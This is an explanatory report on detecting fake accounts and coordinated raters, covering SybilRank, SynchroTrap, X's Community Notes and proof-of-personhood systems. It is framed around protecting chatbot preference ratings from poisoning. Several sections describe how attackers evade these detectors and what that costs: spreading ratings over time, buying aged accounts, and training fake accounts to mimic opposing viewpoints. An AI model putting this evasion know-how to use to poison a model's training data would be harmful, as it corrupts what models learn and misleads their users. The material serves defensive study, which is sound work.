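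Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Fourteen Tuenti employees reviewed accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of these were fake. All of the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Higher in the ranking, the share fell to about 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real users. The researchers estimated that staff could find 180,000 fake accounts in 570 hours with SybilRank, compared with 10,300 hours using reports.

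The 90% figure is the share of accounts at the bottom of SybilRank's list that were fake, and it doesn't measure how many fake accounts SybilRank missed. The team estimated the total number of fakes on Tuenti but couldn't publish the estimate for confidentiality reasons. They also left very new accounts out of the ranking, because a real person who has just joined has few friends and looks like a fake, but this exemption would also help an attacker with new accounts.

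### Fake accounts with real friends

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, examined four methods for detecting fake accounts from social links. They found that each one mainly identified the community around the trusted account. In a test network with two communities of 256 accounts, all four ranked the trusted account's community above the other, although every account was real.

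The team then attached fake accounts to eight real networks. The methods did worse on networks that were more sharply divided into communities, with a correlation of −0.81, and did little better than chance on the most divided ones. Real people outside the trusted account's community looked like fakes. SybilRank places seeds in every large community to address this problem, but a small, isolated group without a seed could still rank low.

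Fake accounts on real networks also didn't behave as the theory assumed. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) expanded a 2011 study of more than 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users. More than 70% of the fake accounts weren't friends with any other fake account according to the article's introduction, and 80% according to a later section. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with about 135,000 friendships inside the group and 9.8 million with real users. Most links inside the group seem to have been accidental, because the software behind fake accounts sent friend requests to popular users, some of whom were other fakes, and fakes accepted nearly every request.

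The difference between the two networks may come from how people joined. Tuenti required an invitation, so each fake account started with at least one friend, often another fake, while Renren let anyone sign up.

A later system, Íntegro, predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that on Tuenti its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so in some part of that comparison at most about 10% of the accounts SybilRank flagged were fake.

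Yang and colleagues had more success detecting fake accounts by how real people responded to them. Real users accepted 26% of friend requests from fakes and 79% of those from other real users. The simplest detector flagged accounts that sent more than 20 requests in a set period, had fewer than half accepted, and had friends who seldom knew each other. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, it caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users.

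Renren used a version of this detector to ban nearly 100,000 accounts in about six months. Complaints equaled 1.5% of bans, and 48% of the complaints came from people trying to recover fake accounts. The rate of wrongful bans could be higher than the complaint rate, which Yang and colleagues treat as an upper limit, because some wrongly banned people probably left without complaining. Facebook later used the same kind of evidence to judge new accounts after only a few friend requests, according to *Friend or Faux* (2020).

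### Finding links on a service without friends

A chatbot's users don't befriend each other, so the company has to infer which accounts belong together from what they share. Renren's data suggest that this can work where friendships fail. Yang and colleagues compared the links that fake accounts posted, using

similarity = (items both accounts shared) / (items either account shared).

Of about 237,000 fake accounts that had posted links, more than half had posted exactly the same links as at least one other account, although few of these matches were between friends. A quarter of these accounts had posted only one link, which makes an exact match more likely.

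On a chatbot, the shared item could be a question, a product or a claim that several accounts rate. The table lists other traces that could link accounts, with innocent explanations for each.

| What the accounts share | Why one owner's accounts may share it | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Addresses cost money | Students in a dormitory |
| Device or browser | One machine runs many accounts | A family with one computer |
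| Payment card | The owner has few cards | Parents who pay for their children |
| Timing | Software runs the accounts in batches | A class doing the same assignment |
| Rated items | The accounts promote the same claim | Customers with the same complaint |

IP addresses alone are weak evidence that accounts are fake. On a single day at Facebook, most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000.

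### SynchroTrap

Facebook tested this approach on a large scale with SynchroTrap, described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). Cao, Yang and colleagues reasoned that attackers have few machines and must meet customers' deadlines, so their accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time.

SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object. The object can be the address the action came from or its target, such as a page that the user liked. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of accounts *i* and *j* over a week is

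matched actions / (actions by *i* + actions by *j* − matched actions).

If two accounts each rate 20 answers and 12 of the ratings match, their similarity is 12 / 28, or 0.43. The system links every pair above a threshold, then flags any connected group above a certain size. An account joins a group if it resembles just one member, so a real person who happens to resemble one fake account could be included. Facebook kept the thresholds secret.

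In August 2013 the system found 1,156 attack campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples of the flagged accounts.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
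| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

If the samples were representative, about 9,100 of the 2.2 million flagged accounts were legitimate. As with SybilRank, the figures don't show how many malicious accounts went undetected. Some of the accounts SynchroTrap caught were real ones that attackers had taken over. Facebook gave accounts in large groups a CAPTCHA and canceled the actions they had taken in the campaign.

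Buying more accounts helps an attacker less against SynchroTrap than against a detector that judges accounts one at a time, because a larger group acting on the same target is easier to detect. The attacker can instead spread the actions over time, but Cao and colleagues prove that this has a limit. If the week contains *w* time windows, the number of accounts that can act on one object undetected is less than the number of ways to choose half of those windows (rounded down).

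The proven limit on how many accounts can escape detection is 35 with seven one-day windows, but about 2 × 10⁴⁹ with 168 one-hour windows, which is too large to be useful. These are upper bounds, so the number that could actually escape may be far smaller. Useful guarantees still need wide windows, which also match more honest users by chance.

Poisoned ratings would be harder to catch than fake likes. Suppose 20 accounts each cast 10 ratings in favor of one product, at random times over 90 days. If ratings matched only when cast within an hour of each other, about nine in ten pairs of accounts would have no matches. If the company counted any two ratings of the product as a match, it would find the attacker's accounts but also link them to real customers. The group would also be much smaller than the campaigns SynchroTrap caught, which averaged about 1,900 accounts. An attacker may have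 more reason to bunch ratings together on a service that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does.

### Clickstream models

Yang and colleagues compared the first 30 days of clickstreams, the sequences of actions users take on a site, from 50,000 fake and 50,000 normal Renren accounts. The fake accounts logged in an average of 3.9 times a day and normal users 1.5 times, but the median visit lasted 48 seconds for fake accounts and six minutes for normal users. Making friends accounted for 63% of the fake accounts' clicks and 12% of normal users' clicks.

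Renren's limits caused some of this pattern. An account could send only 50 friend requests a day and view 100 profiles an hour, so attackers logged in to one account, used up its allowance and moved on to the next. A rate limit on chatbot ratings might produce a similar pattern, with many accounts stopping exactly at the limit.

To classify an account, a company can estimate how often each kind of user moves from one action to the next. The probability of a sequence of actions *s*₁ to *s*ₙ under a model *M* is then

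*P*(*M*) = *P*(*s*₁ → *s*₂) × *P*(*s*₂ → *s*₃) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ₋₁ → *s*ₙ).

The company calculates this under a model of normal users and a model of fake ones, and picks the more probable.

In a hypothetical chatbot example, normal users rate 2% of answers and fake users rate 40%. Rating exactly one of three answers is then 7.5 times as likely for a fake user as for a normal one, but rating exactly one of ten is about four times as likely for a normal user. An attacker can therefore hide a rating among unrated conversations, which a language model can produce for a few cents. Honest people who rate often would also be misclassified as fake.

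Yang and colleagues outline this classifier without reporting its error rates and cite a fuller 2013 account by Gang Wang and others. Cao and colleagues object that comparing everything a user does can hide an attack on one feature, and that the method is too slow for a service of Facebook's size. SynchroTrap therefore examines each feature separately.

Behavior can also expose accounts run by language models, as typing did in the survey experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

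### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

Anthropic relied on links between accounts to detect fake ones in a recent case. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. The companies were allegedly trying to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic did not accuse them of poisoning ratings.

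| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit the company's public product plans |

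The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average of 670. Moonshot's campaign used "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. The campaign also mixed different types of account, which made the coordination harder to see.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. The resellers ran large networks of accounts, spread requests across Anthropic's API and outside cloud services, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Huang's attacker would need about that many accounts to move a model from fifth place to first on Chatbot Arena if each account were limited to 10 battles.

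Anthropic also noticed repetition in the prompts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. A poisoning attack would be harder to spot this way, because it may need only a few hundred ratings. The companies' alleged traffic ran through APIs, and Anthropic does not train on API customers' data by default.

This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which gives no error rate for its detection and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it had long supported. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that many commentators were skeptical and pointed to complaints about how Anthropic had collected its own training data. The article includes no response from the three companies, and at the time Anthropic had announced no lawsuits.

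### Why an accurate detector is often wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 9,900 of the 990,000 real users. An account that it flags is therefore fake only 49% of the time. In general,

precision = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

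where *p* is the share of accounts that are fake, *c* is the share of fakes caught and *f* is the share of real users flagged. The table keeps the same detector and changes only how common fakes are.

| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

Published accuracy figures can mislead because a detector's precision depends on what share of the accounts it checks are fake. Half of the accounts in Yang and colleagues' test were fake, and at that rate their simple detector has a precision of 99.5%. If only 1% were fake, the same error rates would give a precision of 67%. SynchroTrap could reach 99% precision among Facebook's 600 million daily users only because it almost never flagged a real user. It wrongly flagged about 9,100, or one in 66,000 daily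 users.

Combining two detectors helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If the company then acts only when two detectors like the one in the example agree, it flags 9,025 fakes and 99 real users, a precision of 99%. The share of fakes it misses rises from 5% to about 10%. But the mistakes are often related. A student who shares a dormitory's network and pastes in the same assignment as classmates could fail both an address check and a test for similar prompts.

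### Who bears the errors

Like the typing checks in surveys, a detector with a precision of 49% is better suited to excluding ratings than to closing accounts. In the example, discarding the ratings from all flagged accounts removes 1% of the honest ratings and cuts the fake share from 1% to about 0.05%, assuming that all accounts rate equally often.

But if all 9,900 errors fell on a group of 20,000 people who share network addresses, the model would stop learning from about half of that group. New users, members of small communities, families who share a card and people who rate a lot each have a higher risk of being wrongly flagged by at least one of the methods described here. If their tastes differ from other people's, filtering them out also changes what the model learns.

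Renren adjusted its detector using complaints from the people it banned, but people whose ratings a company silently ignores would probably never find out, so they wouldn't complain. To find its mistakes, the company would need to have staff inspect random samples of the accounts it filters out, as Tuenti and Facebook did.

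## Deployed systems that weight people by account age and track record

A trust weight lets a company limit an account's influence without deciding whether the account is fake, as it must when it discards ratings. For example, it can count ratings from a new or slightly suspicious account at a tenth of their normal weight. Social platforms have used such rules for years. X, formerly Twitter, publishes its rules and its users' ratings, so researchers have been able to test how well the rules withstand coordinated raters.

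### How a trust weight enters training

Training on preference pairs adds up a loss for every rating. With trust weights, the program multiplies each rating's loss by the weight *w* of the person who gave it:

total loss = Σ *w* × −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

Suppose Ana has a two-year-old account with a weight of 1 and Ben has a week-old account with a weight of 0.1. They see the same two answers. Ana prefers answer A and Ben prefers answer B. If *d* is the number of points by which the model scores A above B, their combined loss is

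−1 × log σ(*d*) − 0.1 × log σ(−*d*).

This is smallest when *d* = ln(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3, so the reward model learns to score A well above B. With equal weights, the best value of *d* would be 0 and the model would treat the answers as equally good. In general, the best value is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's total weight to B's. Ten week-old accounts that all prefer B would bring *d* back to 0.

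A low weight gives less protection when nobody disagrees. If a user with a weight of 0.1 is the only person who rates two answers about an obscure company, the rating still pushes the model toward the answer that user prefers, but only a tenth as hard in each training step as a full-weight rating would. More training steps, or nine more accounts with the same weight and preference, make up the difference.

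### Who can rate notes on X

Community Notes lets volunteers on X add short corrections to misleading posts. One contributor writes a note, and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note under the post only if enough people with different points of view find it helpful.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, analyzed about 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes from the first four years of Community Notes. Only 7.9% of the notes had reached "Helpful" status. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but have an interest in how it looks.

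To join X's Community Notes, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2026). New contributors start with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and can only rate notes until it reaches five, when they can also write them (Twitter, *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, 2022). Meta sets similar conditions for its own version, including the six months, but accepts two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) in place of a verified phone number (Meta, *Community Notes*).

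X accepts phone numbers only from carriers it trusts, which rules out many of the cheapest numbers. Selvam and colleagues therefore estimate that an eligible account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid plan. That is more than ten times the average price of an American phone code, $0.26. If an attacker had to keep the plan through the six-month wait, each account would cost $18.

### How a rater's record counts

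Community Notes says that it gives more weight to people with a good record, but in practice the weight is mostly 0 or 1. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* sets out the rules as they stood in September 2024. The system scores each note twice, and the second round leaves out anyone who has made fewer than ten ratings or whose rater score is below 0.66. The rater score is

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

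where *t* is the number of the person's valid ratings, *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and *h* is the number of times the person rated an extremely abusive note as helpful. Someone with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.8. A single vote for an abusive note would cut the score to 0.47 and exclude all of that person's ratings from the second round.

A rating is valid only if the rater submits it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict. X releases its data after 48 hours, so without this rule an attacker could look up verdicts and copy them. People who write notes also have to meet conditions on how others rate their notes. Under one condition, a note rated not helpful cancels out five rated helpful, and deleting the note doesn't remove the penalty.

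X's rule, like the influence limiter, bases trust in raters on later verdicts, but it penalizes misuse of that trust much less. An account can qualify with ten ratings, only one of which has to be valid and correct. An account with 90 matches in 100 valid ratings could cast 36 ratings against the eventual verdict, all at full weight, before its score fell below 0.66. The influence limiter would have reduced the account's influence after each harmful rating.

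The score also excludes notes that never receive a verdict, and 88% of the notes in Selvam and colleagues' data had not yet received one. If hostile raters keep a good note from receiving a verdict, their votes against it never become valid and so never lower their scores.

### Why one side's support is not enough

The scoring model predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, as

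predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is the rater's general tendency to approve, *i*ₙ is the quality of the note, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program fits these values to all the ratings, with a small penalty on large values. It is given no information about anyone's politics, but the viewpoint it finds usually corresponds to political orientation. When a person likes a note that shares their viewpoint, the last term accounts for the approval, so *i*ₙ rises little. A note generally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40 to appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that *f*ₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

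Suppose 20 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and another 20 have a viewpoint of 0.5. The mean is 0.17 and no rater is especially lenient or strict, so subtracting the mean leaves 0.83 for a helpful rating and −0.17 for an unhelpful one. Scoring the note then amounts to fitting a straight line to these values, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at zero is the note's quality. If only the raters at −0.5 find the note helpful, the line falls from 0.83 to −0.17, and its height at zero is 0.33. The penalty lowers this to 0.29.

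| Ratings | Share who found the note helpful | Note viewpoint *f*ₙ | Note quality *i*ₙ | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful from one side, 20 not helpful from the other | 50% | −0.89 | 0.29 | No |
| 1,000 helpful from one side, 20 not helpful from the other | 98% | −0.88 | 0.34 | No |
| 20 helpful from each side | 100% | 0 | 0.72 | Yes |

The second row is the most relevant to fake accounts. An attacker who adds 980 accounts with the same viewpoint raises the note's quality by only 0.05, and the note still doesn't appear.

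This strictness also keeps accurate notes from appearing. In June 2026, a false claim spread on X that one candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote more than 50 notes against it, but X showed none of them because raters split by party, according to Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). NewsGuard, which rates news sites, identified false claims about the 2026 midterm elections and found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

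### Accounts that pretend to disagree

An attacker who wants a note to appear needs accounts that seem to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues tested whether an attacker could build such accounts. In the first phase, each fake account rates existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. To do this, the attacker trains a small model to predict each note's quality and viewpoint from its text, then picks the rating closest to the formula's prediction. In the second phase, all the accounts rate the target note as helpful, and the algorithm counts this as agreement across viewpoints.

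In a simulation on real data from X, 100 fake accounts with 100 ratings each ended up with viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many notes fewer than ten extra ratings could lift above 0.40.

| Notes with a quality score below | Fake viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fake viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
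| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes not shown) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the abstract is based on more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached, so 7.0% is better supported. The attack works on notes that already have a fair amount of support, but not on truly bad ones, and notes with more ratings were harder to influence.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's quality. Suppose 20 people at −0.5 rate a note as helpful and nobody else rates it. With the same penalties as before, its quality is 0.35. If one more person at −1 then rates it as not helpful, the line has to drop sharply toward the far left, so it rises toward the middle and the note's quality goes up to 0.50.

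The researchers estimate that pushing one note over the threshold would cost $30.50, for ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at $0.05 each. This appears to leave out the first phase, in which each account makes 100 practice ratings. At the same price per rating, those would add $50, although software could do most of the work.

X runs further checks on top of the scoring model. One looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes. Another recalculates the scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the spectrum. This would block the note in the last example, but it makes an attack with accounts on both sides only slightly harder.

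During the study, X added a check against this attack. People can choose which notes they rate, but X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes. It now recalculates a note's quality from the requested ratings alone, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each one that was asked, and the ten-account attack would cost about $3,000 under the cost model. Selvam and colleagues ran everything offline, and their simulation leaves out honest users who would see a newly published note and vote it down, making a real attack harder.

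### Raters who suppress good notes

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite goal, keeping good notes from appearing. They ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings, because in real data nobody knows which notes are actually helpful or which raters are honest. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as they are on X.

When hostile raters voted against every note they recognized as helpful, the system published only unhelpful notes once those raters made up about 12% of the total. Coordinated raters who attacked only notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of their targets, while other notes appeared as usual. Where honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, between 5% and 19% was enough to block nine in ten of the targeted notes.

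The check on raters' records fails at about the same point. When fewer than about 10% of raters are hostile, they disagree with the final verdicts often enough for the system to remove most of them. Above about 12%, they change the verdicts, so their records look good.

X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters. An attacker would need about 230,000 accounts to equal 20% of them, which would cost roughly $690,000 for one month at $3 each. Suppressing a single note might take fewer accounts, because the simulation assigned notes to raters at random, while a real attacker can send every account to the same note. Selvam and colleagues point out that their attack also works in reverse on notes that X already shows.

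Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on X as not helpful. The note had earned Helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost it about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another one. There is no proof that the subscribers' votes changed the outcome. If they did, checks on account age or phone numbers might not have helped, because the subscribers could have been real people with established accounts.

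### Simpler rules on Wikipedia, Reddit and Yelp

Other large sites use simpler versions of the same idea. English Wikipedia lets an account edit lightly protected pages once it is four days old and has made ten edits, and requires 30 days and 500 edits for some disputed topics. Reddit sorts accounts into quality tiers based on their past behavior, network signals and steps such as verifying an email address. Moderators can use the tiers to hold back posts. Yelp counts only the reviews its software recommends toward a business's star rating.

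Wikipedia's rules are public, so the cost of meeting them is easy to estimate. At one minute per edit and the hypothetical wage of $3 an hour used earlier, ten edits cost $0.50 and 500 edits cost $25. The lower threshold mainly stops people who won't plan four days ahead. Reddit and Yelp keep their formulas private, which makes them harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't run them against simulated attackers the way researchers did with X's code.

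### How attackers get around trust weights

**Buying age.** An old account keeps its creation date and record when it is sold to someone else. An attacker will choose the kind of account that gives the most weight for its price. The prices of the older accounts in this table are invented.

| Age of account | Price | Trust weight | Price of one full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $0.26 | 0.1 | $2.60 |
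| Six months | $0.80 | 0.5 | $1.60 |
| Two years | $4.00 | 1 | $4.00 |

The attacker buys six-month-old accounts, so a full vote costs $1.60, and cutting the weight of new accounts further would not change that. To stop six-month-old accounts from being the cheapest option, the company would have to lower their weight to 0.2, which would raise the cost of a full vote from them to $4.00. Trust weights therefore work best when they follow market prices, and a company that never checks those prices can't know which account age is cheapest for an attacker. Language models also make older accounts cheaper.

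An account can build up a good record and then use all the trust it has earned on one claim, as the example of the 36 hostile ratings under X's rule shows. Lowering an account's weight quickly after bad ratings limits the damage, but most chat ratings are never judged right or wrong.

**Taking over real accounts.** An attacker who takes over a real account, as some did on Facebook, immediately gets its age, track record and payment history. When the owner recovers the account, the company can discard the ratings made during the takeover if it hasn't already trained on them.

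Trust weights also reduce the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users are new and have a weight of 0.1, which gives them about 4% of the total influence. If 70% of new users and 30% of established ones prefer simpler explanations, the true share is 42%, but the weighted share is about 32%. X goes further and excludes new accounts from its fact-checking program for six months. This works for X because a small group of volunteers can rate notes for everyone, but an AI company that did the same would have no ratings to show what confuses people in their first weeks.

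### What carries over to chat ratings

OpenAI's post-mortems on GPT-4o and the main constraints that Nie and colleagues list for Meta's training data don't show whether either company weights ratings by account age or trust.

An AI company could copy X's entry conditions. It already knows how old each account is, and requiring a phone number from a trusted carrier before an account's ratings count would raise the price of a fake account from $0.26 to about $3. The company could also keep ratings and weights private. The attackers in Selvam and colleagues' study could estimate where each of their accounts stood because they could download nearly every rating and the scoring code. Chat users can't see other people's ratings or their own weight.

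The scoring model is harder to copy, because it needs many people to rate the same thing. A note on X had about 69 ratings on average in Selvam and colleagues' data, while a chat answer usually has one reader. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note. With ratings as sparse as on X, it withheld roughly 40% or more in most of their tests, even without hostile raters. Even if a company showed the same answers to many users, it would get far fewer ratings per answer on most questions than X gets per note.

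X's comparison of requested and volunteered ratings seems easier to adapt. Chatbots already sometimes ask users to choose between two answers, while a thumbs up is volunteered. If a company asked for a rating in a random 1% of conversations, an attacker who needed 200 requested ratings would have to hold about 20,000 conversations. At the earlier price of $0.006 per conversation held by a small model, that would cost only $120. Asking only a random 1% of accounts would work better. With a cap of 5 ratings per account, the attacker would need 40 chosen accounts and would have to buy about 4,000 to get them. Those would cost about $1,040 at $0.26 each, or $12,000 if each needed a trusted phone number.

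The company could still train on volunteered ratings and use the requested ones only as a check, as X does. For common questions, the two sets should roughly agree unless someone is interfering. For questions about an obscure company or a rare disease, a 1% sample may contain no honest ratings to compare the attacker's ratings with.

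## Proof of personhood in use

An attacker can buy phone numbers, old accounts and good track records. Proof of personhood is meant to base a company's user count on something scarcer. Each person gets one credential, and services count credentials instead of accounts. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, describe how such a system could work in *Personhood credentials*. They list public input on the design of AI systems as a possible use.

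### What a credential has to do

An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives them a credential that works at many services. Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- **One per person.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Because people can sell, lend or lose credentials, the issuer also has to make them expire or check again that the original holder still has them.
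- **No links between services.** Each service sees a different pseudonym for the same person. Services can't connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the issuer.

The issuer serves as the trusted agency in Douceur's proof, a role that phone carriers fill poorly.

### How a service counts people without identifying them

Suppose Ana wants to open an account with a chatbot.

1. Ana's phone generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
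2. The issuer confirms that Ana has not enrolled before and adds her public key to its list.
3. Her phone combines the private key with the chatbot's name to calculate a code known as a nullifier. The same key and name always produce the same code.
4. The phone sends the chatbot the nullifier and a proof that Ana holds a private key matching some public key on the list, and that she used it to calculate the code.
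5. The chatbot company checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its records. If the code is already there, Ana has an account.

The company can't compute Ana's key from the nullifier. Her phone would send a forum a different code, so the two services couldn't match their records.

Step 4 relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example with small numbers, Ana's private key is 6, and her public key is 8, the remainder after dividing 5⁶ by 23. She picks a random number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The company replies with a random challenge, 4. Ana calculates 3 + 4 × 6 = 27, subtracts 22 because the remainders repeat every 22 powers, and sends 5. The company then checks that 5⁵ and 10 × 8⁴ leave the same remainder, which is 20.

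Without the key, Ana could have prepared for one particular challenge but not for whichever one the company chose. Her random 3 hides the 6. Real systems use much larger numbers and also hide which key on the list the proof is about.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a form of proof of personhood without pseudonyms. The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens for each person in each period without seeing the tokens, so it can't recognize them later. If a chatbot required one token per rating, it could enforce a per-user cap without recording who rated what. But it couldn't link a person's ratings to each other, so it couldn't give less weight to someone with a bad record. Nullifiers would allow both the linking and the reduced weight. Companies that separate feedback from user IDs could also use nullifiers to count each person's ratings.

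### Five ways to check that someone is new

| Route | What the check covers | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | Whether the same eyes have enrolled before | Rent a verified person's credential |
| Government document | Whether the same document has served before | Borrow or buy other people's documents |
| In-person event | Whether each person turns up at the same time as everyone else | Hire stand-ins |
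| Vouching | Whether verified members know the person | Enroll through separate social circles |
| Passkey | Whether a device holds a particular secret key | Use several devices |

Nearly everyone has an iris to scan, but the scan requires special hardware, and outsiders have trouble confirming that the hardware has no backdoor. Checking identity documents avoids this problem but excludes people who have none.

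The European Union's digital identity wallets, which member states must offer by December 2026, look like a good basis for credentials, because each state has to issue identity data that is unique to a person. However, Porcelli points out that the current design lets people hold several pseudonyms at one service, delete them and get new ones. An issuer that allows 10 tokens per pseudonym therefore can't limit each person to 10. The European Commission has discussed limited pseudonyms as a defense against troll farms, but the wallets don't yet support them.

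In-person events avoid the weakness Douceur found in puzzles, because everyone has to attend at the same time and nobody can be in two places at once. According to *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), an attacker could still send a different stand-in for each fake identity and replace the stand-ins from one event to the next.

A passkey is a secret key that a phone or computer stores and uses to sign in, often after a face or fingerprint scan. It shows that someone has the device, but not how many other devices they own.

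### The rented humans of Idena

Idena, a cryptocurrency network that started in August 2019, offers the clearest evidence on whether credentials stay with their owners. Members proved they were human by all solving puzzles at the same time, and newcomers needed an invitation. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) reports 4,012 validated identities and describes the puzzles as proof of personhood because AI could not yet solve them.

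In *Compressed to 0: The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found that Idena verified real people, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed and became a bigger problem than AI. "Puppeteers" ran most of the pools and, at best, paid members to prove their uniqueness at regular intervals. Three entities controlled about 19% of accounts and collected about 24% of the rewards, according to the paper. The problem reached a crisis in May 2022, and Idena changed its design.

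Idena had several thousand members in April 2022, so the three largest entities probably ran a few hundred accounts each. If each account is limited to 5 ratings, 200 accounts can submit 1,000 poisoned ratings, so one of these entities could have enough accounts to attack a model.

The comparison with chatbot feedback isn't exact because Idena paid rewards to every verified account, which gave puppeteers a steady income from their pools. Chatbots don't pay people to rate answers, so an attacker would have to fund the pool.

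### World ID

World, which launched as Worldcoin in July 2023, runs the largest proof-of-personhood system. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and software checks that the person has not enrolled before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World's early development.

By its own counts, World verified people far more slowly in the first seven months of 2026 than in 2025. It reported 17.75 million verified people in January 2026 and said that it had verified one person every 3.6 seconds in 2025 (ZDNet Korea's *월드 "지난해 전 세계 사용자 약 3천800만 명 확보"*, 2026), which comes to about 8.8 million in the year. The total was still "close to 18 million" in April (MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*) and over 18 million, among more than 39 million users, by late July (Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*). Even if the July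 total was almost 19 million, World had added at most about 1.25 million people in nearly seven months.

Demand from services has grown in the meantime. Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign have integrated World ID, and in July the World Foundation sold $52 million of tokens to expand World ID's use (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October, World also introduced tools for banks that combine liveness checks, which test that a live person is in front of the camera, with checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

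By August 2024, several governments had investigated the project or restricted its data collection, claiming that it violated local laws. Adler and colleagues note that some of these governments had since lifted their restrictions.

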